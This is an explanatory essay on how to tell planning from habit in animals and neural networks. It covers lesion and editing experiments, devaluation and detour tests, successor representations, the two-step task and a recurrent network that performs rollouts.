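An intervention with none of these technical faults could still lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. In one experiment, they removed the transistors one at a time from a simulation of the chip and checked whether it could still start each of three video games.

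The lesions were perfect, because each removed exactly one transistor, damaged nothing else and gave the chip no chance to adapt. Some of them stopped one game but not the other two, although no transistor is specialised for a game such as Donkey Kong. Each transistor performs a tiny, general operation that a particular game may happen to depend on. In a brain, we might take the same kind of selective deficit as evidence that the missing part was specialised for the lost behaviour.

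If silencing CA1 impairs one navigation task but not another, CA1 might supply an ordinary operation other than planning that only the impaired task requires. The same could be true of a component whose removal stops a language model from rhyming.

Engineers can check any interpretation of the chip against its design. Researchers can inspect every weight of a neural network, but they have no design that explains what the weights do. The reverse-engineering of the Sokoban network came close to providing one, for a small network and a single game. Complete accounts of large language models have proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of models and now prioritizes work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*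 (2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind. Evidence about planning in the largest models will therefore probably continue to come from partial tests.

### Exact edits and independent animals

Interpretability researchers have far better control over their interventions than neuroscientists do. They can return a network to the same state, run it with and without an edit, and attribute any difference to the edit. A rat never faces the same choice twice in the same state, so neuroscientists have to compare averages over many trials. Network edits can also target particular content, which most interventions in the hippocampus cannot do.

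Content-specific control is easier in parts of the brain where neighbouring cells represent similar things, as in the motion area that Fetsch and colleagues studied. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an experiment in which weak electrical stimulation there changed monkeys' confidence as well as their choices. The effect was much like that of a real change in the moving dots, plus a little noise. This similarity makes it more likely that the rest of the brain treated the artificial signal as a natural one. Place cells are harder to control this way, because neighbouring cells often represent unrelated places.

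Researchers could run a similar check in networks by looking for more than one effect of an edit. For example, if they replace a Sokoban network's short route with a longer one, the network's estimate of future reward should also fall.

Neuroscientists have stronger controls for timing and individual differences. The delayed pulses in ripple experiments show whether an effect depends on when the stimulation arrives. Few network experiments include an equivalent control, though the insertion of "green" into Claude's couplet comes close, because it worked only at the line break. Drugs that wear off also let researchers alternate sessions with and without inactivation. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* recommends this because animals have different habits and their behaviour drifts over time.

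Each animal also has its own brain and learning history, so an effect that appears in all of them is unlikely to be an accident of one individual. Testing one trained network on a thousand games does not rule out such an accident. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic structure in four more Sokoban networks, but Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on only one chess network. Neuroscientists also study animals that move through a maze and act for themselves, and they usually count errors as well as correct choices. Network researchers often select inputs on which the network succeeds, as Jenner and colleagues did with their chess puzzles.

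## Does causal use show planning rather than habit?

A clean intervention, repeated in many animals or networks, can show that behaviour depends on a represented action, but not why the system selected that action. For example, the agent in the T-shaped maze stores the side of a light in one unit of memory and later turns to that side. Changing that memory could show that the turn depends on it, but not whether the agent planned the turn.

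Suppose the arm on the side of the light holds ten food pellets and the other arm holds two. The light flashes on the left, and an experimenter changes the stored bit from "left" to "right" while the agent is still in the stem. The agent now turns right, apart from its usual errors. The edit creates no unnatural activity, because the unit holds "right" on half of all trials, and the agent's behaviour changes to match the new content. The agent therefore makes causal use of the bit, although it is only following a habit.

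Suppose the experimenter does not alter the bit but empties the left arm. The agent learns this by being placed at the end of that arm, without passing through the junction. When the light next flashes on the left, the habitual agent still turns left, because nothing has changed its rule. A planner that knows the left arm is empty turns right at once and collects the two pellets.

Flipping the bit changes the agent's selected action, while emptying the arm changes a reason for selecting it. A planner that stored its choice in the same bit would also act on the flipped bit, so flipping it doesn't distinguish the two agents. Editing a box's route in Sokoban or the last word of a couplet is much like flipping the bit. It can show that a network acts on a plan, but not that the network chose the plan for its consequences.

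### Making an outcome worthless

Psychologists used the lever-pressing form of the revaluation test long before anyone could edit a representation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes illness, after the rats had eaten the pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times, so they had no reason to avoid the food. The rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less in the test. The test has to withhold the pellets, because a rat that received one after each press could learn to stop by trial and error.

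A rat might also press less because the illness has reduced its general motivation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version that controls for this. The rat learns to press two levers, each of which delivers a different flavour of pellet, and the experimenter devalues only one flavour. A rat that knows which lever produces which flavour should avoid only the lever for the devalued one. A rat that relies on how much reward each lever has produced in the past should treat both levers alike.

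After much more training, rats often keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. The movement looks the same as before, and researchers could presumably decode it just as well and trigger it by stimulating the same motor neurons. They can tell that the action has become a habit only because the rats keep pressing after the food is devalued.

### Blocking a route

In lever pressing, a single action produces the outcome, whereas Edward Tolman's maze experiments in the 1940s tested what rats knew about longer routes. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) describes the best known of these experiments, in which rats learned an indirect path to food, then found it blocked and had to choose among many others. If the rats had stored only rewarded movements, they should have taken paths 9 and 10, which were most like the old one. The rats tended instead to choose path 6, which pointed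 towards the food.

Tolman took this as evidence of a mental map. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* warns that textbooks omit the follow-up studies and that the evidence has never been as simple as the usual account suggests. Even if we accept the result, it shows only that the rats knew the direction of the food, and a rat could head that way without predicting where path 6 led.

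A detour test is more demanding, because the animal has to work out which route still leads to the reward. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated one on a grid. An agent first learns the shortest route to a reward. A barrier then blocks that route, and the agent can discover this only from the square next to the barrier. Back at the start, a planner should take the other route on its first attempt. They compared this with *latent learning*, in which an agent explores a maze without reward and is then placed at the reward to learn where it is. An agent that stores only the long-run value of each place fails both tests, while one that stores what each step leads to and chains the steps together when choosing passes both.

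### A stored table of expected visits

Between these two lies the *successor representation*, a stored table of the places an agent expects to visit. For each place s, the table holds a number M(s, s′) for every place s′. This is the number of visits to s′ that the agent expects after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. To evaluate s, the agent multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward at that place and adds up the results:

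value(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × reward(s′)

Consider a simpler T-maze with no light. The left arm leads to box X, which holds ten pellets, and the right arm leads to box Y, which holds two. The agent slips on a tenth of trials, as before, and we ignore the discount for later visits. The row for choosing left then contains 0.9 visits to X and 0.1 to Y, and the row for choosing right contains the reverse, so

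value of left = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

value of right = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

If the experimenter empties box X and shows this to the agent, the values become 0.2 and 1.8, and the agent switches to the right arm on its next trial. Suppose instead that the experimenter leaves the food in place but reconnects the passages so that the left arm leads to Y and the right arm to X. The agent learns this when the experimenter places it at the far end of each arm. The table compares its values for the two turns with those of a habitual agent and a planner.

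| Situation | Habit: left, right | Successor table: left, right | Planner: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 9.2, 2.8 | 9.2, 2.8 | 9.2, 2.8 |
| Box X emptied | 9.2, 2.8 | 0.2, 1.8 | 0.2, 1.8 |
| Passages swapped | 9.2, 2.8 | 9.2, 2.8 | 2.8, 9.2 |

The successor table fails after the swap because of how the agent learns it. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, it adjusts the row for s:

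new row(s) = old row(s) + α × [one visit to s + γ × row(s′) − old row(s)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount for later visits. Only a step taken from s changes the row for s. An agent that starts at the far ends of the arms corrects the rows for those places, but the row for choosing left at the junction still predicts box X until the agent sets out from the junction again. In Russek and colleagues' simulations, the successor representation passed the latent-learning test but failed the detour test at every parameter setting.

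The table also fails after some changes in reward, because it reflects what the agent usually does. If a large reward appears down a side branch that the agent has always avoided, the table predicts almost no visits there, so the agent undervalues every route that leads to the branch.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test of this idea in people. Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and had to say which starting picture they now preferred. Both swaps reverse the right answer. In an experiment with 58 people, preferences shifted after both swaps, but more after the rewards were swapped. A pure planner should adjust equally to both, while an agent with only a successor table should not adjust when the final pictures are swapped.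 People may therefore combine the two methods.

A planner could also produce this pattern if it learned about routes more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes such a planner among the simulations it compares with the choices of 130 people. A second experiment with the original kind of test gives some evidence against slow route learning. It changed only the rewards, but this altered which choice people should make halfway through. People again adjusted less than they did after a simple reward change, as expected if they had stored predictions based on their old choices.

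An agent that uses the successor representation could pass most of the tests described so far. A probe could read likely future places from the representation, editing it would change the agent's choices, and the agent would respond correctly to devaluation. Yet the representation holds only the expected total number of visits to each place, so the agent never forms a possible course of action. Russek and colleagues also simulated agents that rebuild the representation when they choose, and others that update it between choices by replaying past experience. With enough replay, an agent of the second kind could pass a detour test without looking ahead at the moment of choice.

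### Imitating a planner in the two-step task

Akam and colleagues simulated the two-step task with the same probabilities used for the rats and found that an agent can imitate planning without predicting where its choice will lead. This is possible because the links between the choice ports and the outcome ports never change.

One such agent treats the last outcome as a cue. It learns four rules, such as "after water on the right, choose B" and "after no water on the right, choose A". If it chooses A, lands on the right through a rare transition and gets water, it switches to B, as a planner would. But its choice depends only on the most recent trial, while a planner's estimates depend on several. Researchers can therefore detect this strategy by checking whether earlier trials also affect the choice.

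A *latent-state* agent is harder to detect. It estimates the probability that the right port is currently the better one, then follows a fixed rule that links each possibility to a choice. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent and gets water on the right. The better port gives water on 80 per cent of visits and the worse one on 20 per cent, so

P(right is better) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

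The agent now chooses B because its rule for "right is better" is "choose B", without working out that B usually leads right. Its estimate combines many past trials, so their influence fades gradually, as it does for a planner. In the simulations, it earned about as much as the planner and looked very similar in the standard analyses. Fitting detailed models to the choices distinguished the two agents, but Akam and colleagues had 100,000 simulated trials for each agent and knew the exact strategies. Real animals provide less data and may mix strategies.

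The positive planning index of the 19 rats in Miller and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that they planned. Even when silencing a region lowers the index, the rats may not have been planning, because the drug or light may have disturbed an estimate of which port is better.

A habit learner can appear to plan in this task. It tends to repeat choices it already strongly favours, and these are usually correct. Correct choices also produce more rewards after common transitions and more failures after rare ones. These two kinds of trial therefore tend to precede a repeated choice, even though the agent ignores the transitions when it learns. Adding a regression term for whether each choice was correct removed the false sign of planning (p = 0.67).

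Akam and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Researchers can occasionally reverse the links between choices and outcome ports. Water on the right then no longer points to one fixed choice. An agent could still store a rule for every combination of links and rewards, but it would have more to learn.
- They can limit training, so animals have less time to discover the fixed relationship. This also limits the data. People usually complete only about 200 trials after learning how the task works, so they are less likely to be using such rules.
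- They can look for differences between the strategies in neural activity.

Making the task more rewarding for planners does not solve the problem. In the original version for people, a simulated planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple habit learner on 55.8 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no gain in accuracy from planning. In the simplified version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent and the habit learner on 59.4 per cent. But planning is worthwhile there because good and bad options differ more clearly, and that difference also makes it easier to learn how rewards relate to choices.

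Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, tried the first remedy with 17 mice. The mice behaved very differently when the links could reverse than when they were fixed, which suggests they used different strategies. With reversals, a mixture of planning and habit fitted their choices best. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, represented which port an action would lead to. Experiments with light showed that the mice needed this region to use what they had just learned about the links, but not to repeat rewarded actions. This is better evidence of planning than a lower index in the fixed task, because it connects a brain region to knowledge of consequences. But it concerns how the mice updated that knowledge, which may happen well before they evaluate their next choice.

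Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, kept the links fixed and used neural activity instead. They could not tell a planner from a latent-state agent using the choices of 18 mice. But a reward at one port lowered the dopamine response when a mouse reached the other port on the next trial. We would expect this if the mice knew that one port is good when the other is bad, whereas the standard planning model learns about each port separately. The mice therefore probably inferred a latent state. However, they could have combined that inference with planning, so the dopamine signals don't show that a fixed rule produced their choices.

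### Changing the consequence but not the action

A more decisive experiment would combine revaluation with editing. The experimenter would edit the represented consequence of an action, or the represented value of that consequence, without editing the representation of the action, and see whether the choice changes. In the T-maze with boxes, this means changing the agent's representation from "X holds ten pellets" to "X is empty" before it chooses. A planner should then turn right, even though the maze is the same and the experimenter has not edited the agent's representation of either turn. A habitual agent might also represent the contents of X, but editing that representation should not affect its turn.

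The edit has to come early enough, because if a planner has already settled on "left" and doesn't check its plan again, changing the represented contents of X will have no effect. Researchers would also need to confirm that they had changed the consequence and not the action. Probing for the planned turn immediately after the edit could help.

The edit could also work without any prediction, if the agent has learned to avoid turning left whenever "X is empty" is active. To rule this out, the experimenter could swap the passages and let the agent learn the new layout. The same edit should then turn a planner away from the right arm, which now leads to X, while an agent with a fixed association would still avoid the left. Swapping the passages without letting the agent set out from the junction would also distinguish a planner from an agent that uses a successor table.

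Researchers came fairly close to such a test with a network that plays Sokoban. They changed the negative activity at a wall to positive, and the network kept a route it would normally have erased. But the same channels carry both the route and the signals that erase it, so the edit did not fully separate the action from its consequence. Nobody has found a separate estimate of each plan's reward in that network, so there is no known value to edit.

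### A network that is known to plan

To interpret such tests, it helps to know what they find in a system that certainly plans, such as the network that Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. The network moves through small mazes of 16 squares, trying to reach a hidden goal as often as possible in 20 seconds. At each point it can take a real step, which takes 400 milliseconds, or do a *rollout*, which takes 120. In a rollout, the network samples up to eight imagined moves from its current policy and uses a learned model of the maze to predict where they lead. It then receives the imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal. The researchers built in the ability to do rollouts, but the network had to learn when to do them and how to use the results.

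To measure the effect of a rollout, they stopped each network just after it had found the goal and moved to a new starting point. They generated rollouts from the same maze, position and hidden state until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. They then compared the probability of the first imagined move before and after each rollout. A successful rollout made that move more likely, and an unsuccessful one made it less likely.

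As the earlier model of replay and choice predicts for a deliberating animal, the effect of representing an option depends on how good the option is. An intention formed beforehand cannot explain the difference, because the history and hidden state were identical.

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether extra processing time alone would help. On average, each additional forced rollout shortened the network's path to the goal, up to at least 15 rollouts. When they set the feedback from the rollouts to zero but let the network run for as long, the path shortened much less. Similar controls would be useful for networks that play better when they wait. In a network like the one Jensen and colleagues tested, an experimenter could also keep the imagined moves fixed and change only the signal for success.

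The researchers then looked for the same pattern in recordings of rats that had to return to a home well in a maze with movable walls. The rats' next step matched the first replayed step more often when the replay reached home without crossing a wall (p < 0.001). The difference was not significant on trips to a well whose location the rats did not know (p = 0.129). When a rat produced several replays before setting off, the later ones were more likely to reach home. These results fit the model, but a rat that had already decided to go home might produce the same matches. In the network, the researchers could compare a good replay with a bad one from the same starting state, but nobody has done this in rats.

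### Is planning a matter of degree?

The same network can plan at one moment and react at the next. Jensen and colleagues' trained networks performed rollouts on about 30 per cent of their steps, mostly early in a trip and far from the goal. Rollouts became less frequent as training went on, and larger networks often performed fewer than smaller ones. With enough experience and capacity, a network can store much of what it would otherwise have to work out. The 94 people the researchers tested on the mazes showed a similar pattern, pausing longest before setting off and when the goal was far away.

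Akam and colleagues suggest thinking of planning and habit as the ends of a spectrum. Their latent-state agent applies a stored rule to a situation it has to infer, and the successor representation combines stored predictions with current rewards. Both require some computation at the time of choice, but less than a planner that chains individual steps together.

But a single scale would hide important differences. The successor table still works when a box is emptied but fails when the passages change. The latent-state agent adapts when the better port changes but fails when the links reverse. Reporting which changes a system can handle before any new practice is more informative than giving it one score for planning. The distinction between planning and habit is still meaningful on a gradual scale. A system that looks up most of its moves but works out the consequences of one doubtful move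 is planning at that move.

The interpretation of these tests depends partly on the stage of training. Researchers usually train animals for weeks before recording or silencing neural activity, and study networks at the end of training. By then, the system may have stored the answers to a task meant to require planning. If devaluing the outcome or editing its representation has no effect at that stage, the same test could still show planning earlier in training or in an unfamiliar maze.
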